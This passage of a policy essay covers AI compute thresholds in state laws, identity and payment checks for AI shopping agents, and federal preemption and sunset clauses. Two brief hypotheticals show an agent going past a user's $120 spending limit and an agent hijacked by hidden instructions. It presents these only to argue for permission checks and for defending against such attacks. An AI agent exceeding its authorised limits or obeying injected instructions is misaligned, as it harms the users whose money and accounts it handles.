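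A fixed perplexity limit could also become outdated quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's score improved by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.1 below the current score would last four and a half years at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then applied two years of research at once, in which case the fast rate may not continue. But anyone who set a limit in 2025 by extrapolating the earlier trend would have greatly overestimated how long it would last.

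### The number, the unit and the office

A reporting law contains three choices that could last for different lengths of time. The first is the threshold number, 10<sup>26</sup>, and the second is the unit, training computation. The third is the reporting machinery, which consists of the state offices, their staff and files, and the compliance teams that send them reports. The scores below are for the two American state laws as they stand in December 2026.

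| Question | Number | Unit | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Control | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Expiry | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The machinery scores 1 for recall because files and reporting systems would remain after a repeal until someone dismantled them. All three choices score 1 for coordination because each state would have to change its own law. The unit and the machinery score 1 for reliance because companies have to track training computation and run reporting procedures, but little depends on the exact number. Some critics of the number want it higher and others want it lower. The unit has many critics, but it doesn't clearly hurt any organized group. California's annual review covers both the number and the unit, but neither law requires anyone to reconsider the offices.

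All three score 1 for control, the question that best separated the internet choices, so they differ only on questions that provide weaker evidence. The EU's computing threshold would score 0 for control because the Commission can change it without a new law.

The totals suggest that the numerical threshold will be the first to go, but it has already outlasted the federal system that introduced it. This is partly because the Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule and so had little administrative structure to preserve. The US AI Safety Institute, which did have staff, survived the revocation under a new name. The threshold could also stay in state statutes while losing its meaning. Changing it requires a vote in each state, and Mahoney and Thelen's account predicts that rules drift when formal change is easy to block.

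The reporting system is the part most likely to last, especially in New York. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that large developers will fund the new office through assessments, so its budget should be safer from cuts than one funded by general taxes. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. California lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state approves that rule, so a new federal system would not necessarily close the state's office. If legislators replaced the FLOP threshold with one based on test results or perplexity, the same staff could keep collecting reports, mostly from the same companies.

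## Identity rules for AI agents

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent may want to know whether the customer is a machine, which AI system it is, who it is acting for, and what that person has allowed it to do. People often call all of these "agent identity", but each question needs a different check. Companies and standards bodies are writing most of the identity rules, unlike the compute thresholds, which legislators spread by copying one another's laws.

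Consumer agents have spread quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). The number of people who let an agent spend their money may be much smaller than the number of accounts.

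### One purchase and its checks

Suppose Ben tells his agent to buy one pair of running shoes for no more than $120. The agent first loads the shop's product page. Websites usually guess what a visitor is by looking at its internet address and its user-agent string, a line of text naming the browser or other program. Anyone can fake the string, and the address may belong to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers.

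The agent then logs in to Ben's account. The login shows that the agent has Ben's password, but not that Ben agreed to this purchase. At checkout, the bank can check whether the card is genuine and the amount is normal for Ben, but it doesn't know about the $120 limit unless someone tells it.

| Question | A possible check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a machine? | The agent discloses it | The agent imitates a person's browser |
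| Which system is it? | A signed web request | The operator starts again under a new name |
| For whom does it act? | A credential from the user | The agent hands the task to another agent |
| What may it do? | A payment token with limits | The limits leave out part of the instruction |

If the agent orders two pairs for $240, it is still a genuine agent acting for a real customer, and only a check of its permissions would catch the mistake. The same is true if a thief hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, as happened to Ana's agent in the liability example. A strict spending limit would protect Ben better than any identity check.

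### Signed web requests

The Web Bot Auth working group at the IETF, the internet's standards body, is developing a way for websites to recognize particular bots and agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the method. An agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key from that address, checks the signature, and can then welcome, limit or block whoever uses the address. The operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because websites identify it by the address.

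A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether Ben approved the purchase. An operator with a bad reputation can set up a new address. A missing signature proves nothing either, since most web requests, including those people make themselves, are unsigned.

The simplest permitted signature covers the name of the website but not the page or order, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it elsewhere on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They provide no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can delete the key from its published list, but a shop that saves the list for a day could keep accepting the key for up to a day.

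The working group's first version dates from September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates it. Companies are already using the protocol before the standard is finished. Some still send a header in a format from an earlier draft, which the current draft lets websites accept, so the protocol has legacy code before it has become a standard. A separate draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would add a standard description of each signed bot and a way to list them.

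### Credentials that show who sent the agent

A signature from the agent's operator would not tell the shop that Ben had sent the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a way to show this that builds on OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets people give an app access to their calendar without revealing their password. Ben's login provider would issue one token that identifies Ben and another that describes the agent. A third, the delegation token, would link the two and list what the agent may do. Shops could check the tokens with software similar to what they already use.

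*AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth fits agents badly without changes because it assumes that a person is there to click "allow" and that authority passes in a single step to one app. Developers who use it unchanged have to let the agent reuse the user's token, which makes the agent look like the user, or give it a key with far too much access. A vault can help by keeping the real credentials and giving the agent only an easily cancelled reference to them. Chains of agents are harder to handle. If the user's agent delegates to a price-comparison agent, which then delegates to a checkout agent, no standard ready for everyday use lets the shop trace the order back to the user.

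In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system, meaning one running copy, its own identifier, which could include a record of past incidents. They suggest that adding the user's identity may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes these identifiers from certification, which gives assurance about an agent's behavior, and from identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company. This link need not be public. Similarly, anyone can report a license plate number, but only some people can look up the owner.

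Somebody would have to keep the records for such a system. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identifiers that agents generate cryptographically, so that no central provider controls them. But one operator could generate many identifiers, so Ben's shop would still need some other link to a person before it could hold anyone responsible.

NIST, the US government's standards agency, would rather adapt existing protocols than design new ones. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, outlines a possible project. The work would include examining logs that trace each action to an agent and then to the human who gave it permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST received more than 600 formal responses,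 according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), written for a conference session on 10 November. Companies don't have to follow NIST's designs, but government contracts can give them a reason to.

### Payment tokens and agent protocols

Card companies are focusing on what an agent may buy. A payment token replaces a card number, and the card network can restrict it to one shop or amount and cancel it at any time. If Ben approves a token for up to $120 to buy shoes, the network can refuse a $240 order, but it can't tell whether the agent chose the right pair. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) argues that controlling the transaction matters more than controlling the assistant people talk to.

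Visa and Mastercard are cooperating on standards while selling competing products. In August, they and about two dozen other companies formed a group to standardize how agents get authorization (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). In September, they started work with the payment company Ant International on a "Know-Your-Agent" framework, which should help card networks and digital wallets recognize trusted agents while each keeps its own risk controls (The Straits Times, 2026, *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*). A week later, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) described both networks' own tools for managing agent risk.

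Technology companies have also developed protocols for agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed "mandates" that record what a user told an agent to buy. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed a protocol for checkout inside a chatbot. Other protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, connect agents to tools and data. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises shops not to wait for a single winner, because these protocols do different jobs and are becoming layers that work together.

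### Laws on contracts and disclosure

American law settled a quarter of a century ago that software agents can make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, a contract made by these programs can be valid even if nobody on either side knew about it at the time. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because an electronic agent made it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

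The drafters had simpler programs in mind, such as automatic ordering systems, but their definition is broad enough to cover Ben's agent. Applying the old text to such agents would be another case of conversion. Ben probably can't get out of the purchase by arguing that software made it. It is less clear whether he must pay for the second pair. The 1999 act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, but it doesn't clearly cover mistakes made by their own agent.

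Disclosure laws deal mainly with whether something is a machine. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to deceive a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Maine passed a disclosure law for commercial chatbots in 2025. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Ben's agent might therefore have to disclose that it is AI when it writes to a shop assistant, but not when it fills in a form that only a server processes.

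China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden data that names the provider. These identify the source of a text or picture, which is of little use to a shop that receives an order from an agent. Singapore's voluntary framework of January 2026 addresses agents more directly. It recommends giving them identities, limiting their permissions and making specific people accountable for them.

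### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American dispute over whether an agent must identify itself involves Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, and the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon refused permission before Comet's release and Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon block the assistant.

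Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). A district judge granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026, but stays during the appeal kept it from taking effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

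On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not the assistant, accesses Amazon's computers. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminally liable for using an AI browser. Civil liberties groups had supported Perplexity's argument in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) and in a brief described in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

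The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide their identity. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as limiting their decision to hacking law and the facts before them. The result might differ for an agent whose developer's servers contact Amazon directly. The judges also left Amazon free to restrict access through its contracts with users. Contract claims can succeed. The data company hiQ won a ruling against LinkedIn under the same hacking law, but another judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

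Amazon now relies on contracts and blocking. It began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026). Federal law therefore doesn't generally require an agent to identify itself, but a shop can refuse any agent it detects.

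### Which layer will lock in first

The signing format seems likely to lock in first. In Arthur's model, a choice locks in early when adopters have weak preferences, gain a lot from compatibility and join in large blocks. Most shops probably don't care which format they use, as long as agents use it too. Cloudflare, where Meunier works, handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites and can check signatures on their behalf, so its decision could bring in millions of adopters at once.

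Agent developers have a reason not to sign their agents, because a signed agent is easier to block. Perplexity refused to identify its assistant in this kind of situation. But the incentive may reverse as signing spreads. Suppose a shop receives 100 unsigned visits from software, of which 80 are harmless and 20 abusive. If three-quarters of the harmless visitors start signing, only 20 harmless ones remain unsigned, and the abusive share of unsigned software traffic rises from 20% to 50%. The shop then has more reason to block unsigned software, which gives the remaining honest developers more reason to sign.

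Payment formats may stay open longer. A shop can accept several protocols through its payment processor, and Page's argument about typewriters implies that early sales matter less when buyers can use both products. The question of who writes the payment rules could be settled sooner. Visa and Mastercard already have contracts with banks and shops almost everywhere, and they can change those contracts without a legislature. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is moving to whoever decides what the software may do.

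Credentials that trace a chain of agents will probably be last, since nobody has a finished standard to adopt.

A private standard could therefore settle how agents identify themselves before any law does, though not whether they have to. The IETF's rule against third-party cookies failed because browser makers ignored it, so the success of Web Bot Auth depends more on what large websites demand than on when the IETF finishes it. A legislature that later wanted to require identification would probably adopt the format already in use, along with its weaknesses, including the lack of a way to cancel stolen keys.

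### Accountability, privacy and control

The best reason to require identification is that anyone harmed by an agent needs to find a person or company to hold responsible. Identification also lets a shop block one misbehaving agent without blocking all of them. It works less well against deliberate fraud, because a thief can register a new web address for a few dollars. Shops may respond by distrusting every new address, which would also hurt honest startups.

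Signing can make people easier to track. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to a particular person and suggest keys that represent a company or role. If millions of people use Muse under one key, a website learns only that Muse visited. But someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer may be the only user of their key, so a website could recognize them on every visit, much as a third-party cookie would. People who avoid large companies to protect their privacy could therefore end up with less privacy than those companies' users. The protocol has no anonymous option, and agents that don't want to identify themselves are supposed to use something else.

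Identity rules could also affect people who don't use agents. An agent that works through an ordinary browser can look like its user, so a shop that wants to block unsigned software may start asking people to prove they are human.

Identification also gives large platforms more control over their competitors. Amazon argues that shopping agents should respect a website's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to suppress a rival that weakens its advertising. Both could be right, since Amazon has an interest in protecting customers' passwords and a commercial interest in what those customers see. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, Eric Goldman sees no easy answer, because websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors but tend to claim too much of it. He adds that if every site wrote its own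 rules for agents, people could break contracts without knowing it.

Identity binding seems the better compromise for most purchases. The shop would see a reference number, and a court could order whoever keeps the records to reveal the person behind it. The record keeper would need strong security, because a list of who uses which agent would attract hackers and governments. Legislators could also require agents to identify themselves without letting platforms refuse them freely. For example, they could forbid the largest platforms to exclude competitors' agents without a good reason. This would protect users' choice better than a disclosure rule alone, though regulators would have to decide what counts as a good reason.

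### Scoring protocols, registries and disclosure duties

The table scores the Web Bot Auth protocol twice, as it stands in December 2026 and as it might stand after several years of wide use. It also scores California's existing bot-disclosure law and a hypothetical public registry of agents and their operators, run by a group of companies, a few years after it opens.

| Question | Protocol now | Protocol after wide use | Public registry | Disclosure law |
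|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coordination | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reliance | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Control | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Expiry | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The protocol's total rises more than any other because its users would change from a few large companies to a large group that no one controls. With a total of 10, it would be nearly as hard to replace as IPv4, which scored 11. A new version could run beside the old one, but websites would have to keep accepting the old one for as long as popular agents used it.

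The registry scores 1 for recall because people could copy its entries before anyone removed them. The directory of domain owners had a similar total score, but European privacy law still closed most of it to the public. A registry that published only companies' names would be less exposed to such a law than one that listed individuals.

California's disclosure law will probably last, since it costs companies little and no organized group suffers much from it. But the law protects people whom a bot misleads, so it will cover a shrinking share of commerce if agents increasingly buy from other software.

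Of these choices, only the protocol will get much harder to change simply because people use it. Today, a working group and a few large companies could add a faster way to cancel stolen keys, or a form of signing that does not reveal a lone user. After wide adoption, every website and agent that wanted the improvement would have to install it.

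## End dates, federal preemption and other ways to keep a rule open to change

Preemption, where federal law displaces state law on the same subject, determines who can correct a mistake. California's legislature can shorten the state's 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents if it proves too long. But if a federal law bars states from setting such deadlines, only Congress or a federal agency can make that change.

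Suppose ten state legislatures are considering AI laws, and each independently has a one in ten chance of fixing a particular flaw within a year. The chance that at least one of them fixes it is about 65%, compared with 10% if only Congress may act and has the same chance as a single state. But if each state also has a one in ten chance of passing a harmful rule, developers have about a 65% chance of facing at least one. Opponents of preemption tend to worry about flaws going uncorrected, while supporters tend to worry about harmful rules.

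### From an executive order to the FRONTIER Act

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws, originally meant to last ten years, from a budget bill. In December President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. He signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. The order can't cancel state laws, and a later president could revoke it.

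The White House followed with a legislative framework, which calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would let states keep general laws against fraud and laws to protect children.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the end date would force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue". It also describes the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" rather than preempted. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes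 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no such distinction in the draft, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt all three laws.

More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

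The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The narrower bar won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. But it has no end date, whereas the broader restriction it replaced was temporary.

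The bill prohibits states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations", but California could argue that a law in force since January 2026 isn't new. The sponsors' summary names that law as a target, so a court would have to decide. The prohibition would also take effect on enactment, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. States might therefore have to stop enforcing their own requirements before the federal ones begin.

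By early September the bill was still in the House committees that received it in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse in January if this Congress does not pass it. Axios had predicted that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably replace the bipartisan one as the basis for legislation.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn a floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call. Congress could instead set a federal minimum and let states keep stricter laws. States could then add to a federal rule that was too weak, but only Congress could relax one that was too strict. The Clean Air Act offers a compromise for car emissions. California may apply for a waiver to set stricter standards, and other states may copy them, so manufacturers face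 at most two sets of rules. A waiver is less secure than a state's ordinary power to legislate. In 2025 Congress voted to cancel three of California's waivers, and the state sued.

### One national rule or many state rules

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) goes further, arguing that a federal law will help consumers and industry only if it preempts state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

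The cost argument is fairly weak for frontier safety laws. Their main duties fall on companies that can easily afford lawyers, and a developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. Cost matters more for laws that also cover startups, such as California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Another argument for national rules is that developers rarely build a separate model for each state, so California's legislators can end up setting policy for people in Texas who can't vote them out.

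The best evidence for state experiments is the FRONTIER Act. It uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold as the state laws and the same casualty and dollar figures to define a catastrophe. It also closes a gap in California's law by making developers report stolen model weights even if nobody has been hurt. Because a state had gone first, Congress could build on its law and correct the flaws. If states were permanently barred from legislating in these areas, none could try out the next correction.

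State experiments have not been very bold, though. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most demanding state bills failed, and those that passed mostly mirrored what companies already did. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states that have enacted such laws, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because the three laws are similar, we can learn less from them about what works than we could from three different ones.

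### Would a three-year bar end after three years?

Congress and the WTO each adopted a temporary ban in 1998. Congress kept extending its ban on internet access taxes until it became permanent, but the WTO's ban on customs duties ended because any member could block its renewal. A three-year bar on state AI laws would be more like the tax ban, because Congress could extend it in a spending bill and state governments would have no vote.

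The states would probably fight harder this time, because they would be giving up laws they already enforce rather than taxes most of them had never collected. But DLA Piper notes that the June draft's main federal safety duties would also end after three years. Developers would want to renew the bar on state laws, and safety groups would want to renew the duties, so each side would have a reason to accept extending both.

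The same draft would extend to 2035 a law from 2015 that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The law was due to expire in 2025, and it lapsed for six weeks that autumn during a government shutdown. Roll Call reports that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, a separate issue, have partly held up a long-term renewal. A bar on state AI laws could easily follow the same course when it reaches its end date, with short extensions and perhaps a brief lapse.

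If the bar ended, state laws still on the books would generally become enforceable again without a new vote.

### What happens if nobody acts

Legislators have several ways to keep a rule open to change. These differ mainly in what happens when everyone is too busy or too divided to decide.

| Device | If nobody acts | Who gains from that |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Those the rule restricts |
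| Scheduled review | The rule stays | Those the rule benefits |
| Threshold an agency may change | The number stays, but its effect drifts | Depends on which way it drifts |
| Pilot period | The trial ends | Those who preferred the old rule |
| Staged commitment | The next stage begins | Those the next stage protects |

Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of proving good, and Congress has a 50% chance of repealing a bad permanent rule or renewing a good one that is due to expire. If the rule is permanent, a bad rule survives in 20% of cases. If it has a sunset clause, a good rule disappears in 30%. The sunset clause is better only if keeping a bad rule does more than one and a half times as much harm as losing a good one. This ratio doesn't depend on how often Congress acts, as long as Congress is equally likely to repeal a bad rule and renew a good one. In practice, Congress is more likely to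 do whichever an organized group wants.

The FRONTIER Act would have a new Commerce Department official review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. The official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them. The bill is therefore easier to loosen than to tighten, although an unchanged computing threshold would cover more models as training runs use more computing power.

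Under its emergency powers, by contrast, inaction favors the developer, because restrictions expire on their own. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for 90. The Secretary could renew the 90-day order any number of times, but would have to make a new written finding each time. But because renewal takes only one official's decision, an order could last much longer than 90 days if the danger continued.

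### How often sunset clauses end anything

A sunset clause ended the federal ban on many semiautomatic rifles and large magazines, often called the assault weapons ban. Congress passed the ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. Gun-rights groups then turned against the combined bill, and the Senate rejected it by 90 votes to 8. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban expired that September.

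Letting the federal assault weapons ban expire in 2004 was much easier than restoring it. A Senate attempt failed in 2013, and a new ban passed the House by 217 votes to 213 in 2022 but got no further. Opponents didn't need a majority to end the ban or to block its return, so a sunset clause can replace one lasting default with another.

By contrast, Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which it passed in 2008 with an end date. The section lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants, and this also picks up messages to and from Americans. Before each renewal, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, security officials warned that a lapse would be dangerous, and few legislators wanted to be blamed for an attack.

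The end dates still gave critics regular chances to change the program. Without one, the House might not have voted in 2024 on requiring a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages, a proposal that failed in a 212 to 212 tie. Congress also added limits on FBI searches that year, but widened the range of companies that could be required to help.

State sunset laws provide a broader test than these two famous cases. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. About a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. Many of the reviews covered occupational licensing boards, yet the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years of a state ending licensing for an occupation. Pierson's account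 of organized beneficiaries would predict this, since license holders attend the hearings and their customers mostly don't.

End dates on federal spending programs are often weaker still. Many authorizations expire, but the date serves only as a reminder because Congress can keep funding the programs anyway. According to the Congressional Budget Office, Congress provided more than $500 billion in 2024 for activities whose authorizations had run out.

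Sunset clauses seem to end laws less often than their wording suggests. A law is most likely to lapse when its opponents can block renewal without being blamed for what follows. Developers who oppose an AI reporting duty might be able to do this, because the public would hardly notice if the reports stopped.

### What a trial period can teach

A pilot works best when its effects show up quickly. For seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city center. Traffic fell by about a fifth, then rose again when the trial ended on schedule. Residents narrowly voted to bring the charge back, and it became permanent in 2007.

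Other pilots continue past their planned end. In 1996 Congress created a trial system for employers to check whether new workers were legally allowed to work in the United States. It was supposed to last four years, but the system, now called E-Verify, is still running, and some states require employers to use it.

Rules against AI catastrophes are hard to test in this way because catastrophes are rare. Suppose the annual risk is 1% without a rule and 0.5% with it. The chance of getting through three years without a disaster would be 97% without the rule and 98.5% with it, so three quiet years would be very weak evidence that the rule worked. A three-year trial could still show what compliance costs and whether companies file useful reports, so a review makes more sense than automatic expiry.

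### Europe moves its deadlines

The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. But the technical standards that would explain how to comply were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to move the date to December 2027. They also agreed to move the date for AI built into products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028.

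The Commission can change the computing threshold by itself, but changing these dates required an amendment to the law. The amendment had to pass before the first deadline, or the duties would have begun whether or not the standards were ready. The law changed in less than a year, even though an amendment can be blocked at many points. The fixed date helped because it gave everyone who wanted a delay the same reason to hurry.

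Postponing a duty is probably easier than repealing it. Nobody has to admit that the rule was wrong, and the people it would protect don't yet have a benefit to lose. The delay left most of the high-risk rules intact. But it rewarded companies that had waited, since those that had prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to. Some companies will now expect another delay and put off preparing, which would make the next deadline harder to enforce.

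### What flexibility costs

Businesses invest less when they can't tell how long a rule will last. American wind farms had long relied on a tax credit that Congress renewed for a few years at a time. Developers rushed to finish projects before the credit was due to expire at the end of 2012, and new capacity fell from about 13,000 megawatts that year to about 1,100 in 2013. Some of the drop came from developers finishing projects early, but factories and trained crews still had very little work for a year.

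An AI auditing firm would face a similar problem. Suppose it costs $30 million to set up and then earns $12 million a year. If the auditing duty lasts three years, and the government takes the first year to license anyone, the firm earns $24 million and loses $6 million. If the duty lasted five years, the firm would make $18 million. A short end date could therefore leave the law without enough auditors, and Congress might then conclude that auditing doesn't work.

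Temporary rules also encourage repeated lobbying. Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981 as a temporary measure and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar has argued that such deadlines help politicians raise money, because companies have to seek each renewal. Large AI developers can afford repeated lobbying more easily than the people an AI system might harm.

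These costs are higher for a federal duty than for a bar on state laws, which needs no auditors or new offices. Congress could therefore put an end date on the bar alone and make the federal duties permanent, subject to review. If Congress then did nothing, states would regain the power to correct mistakes, and the auditing system would continue. Developers would have to ask Congress to extend the bar, and they can get its attention more easily than anyone else involved.
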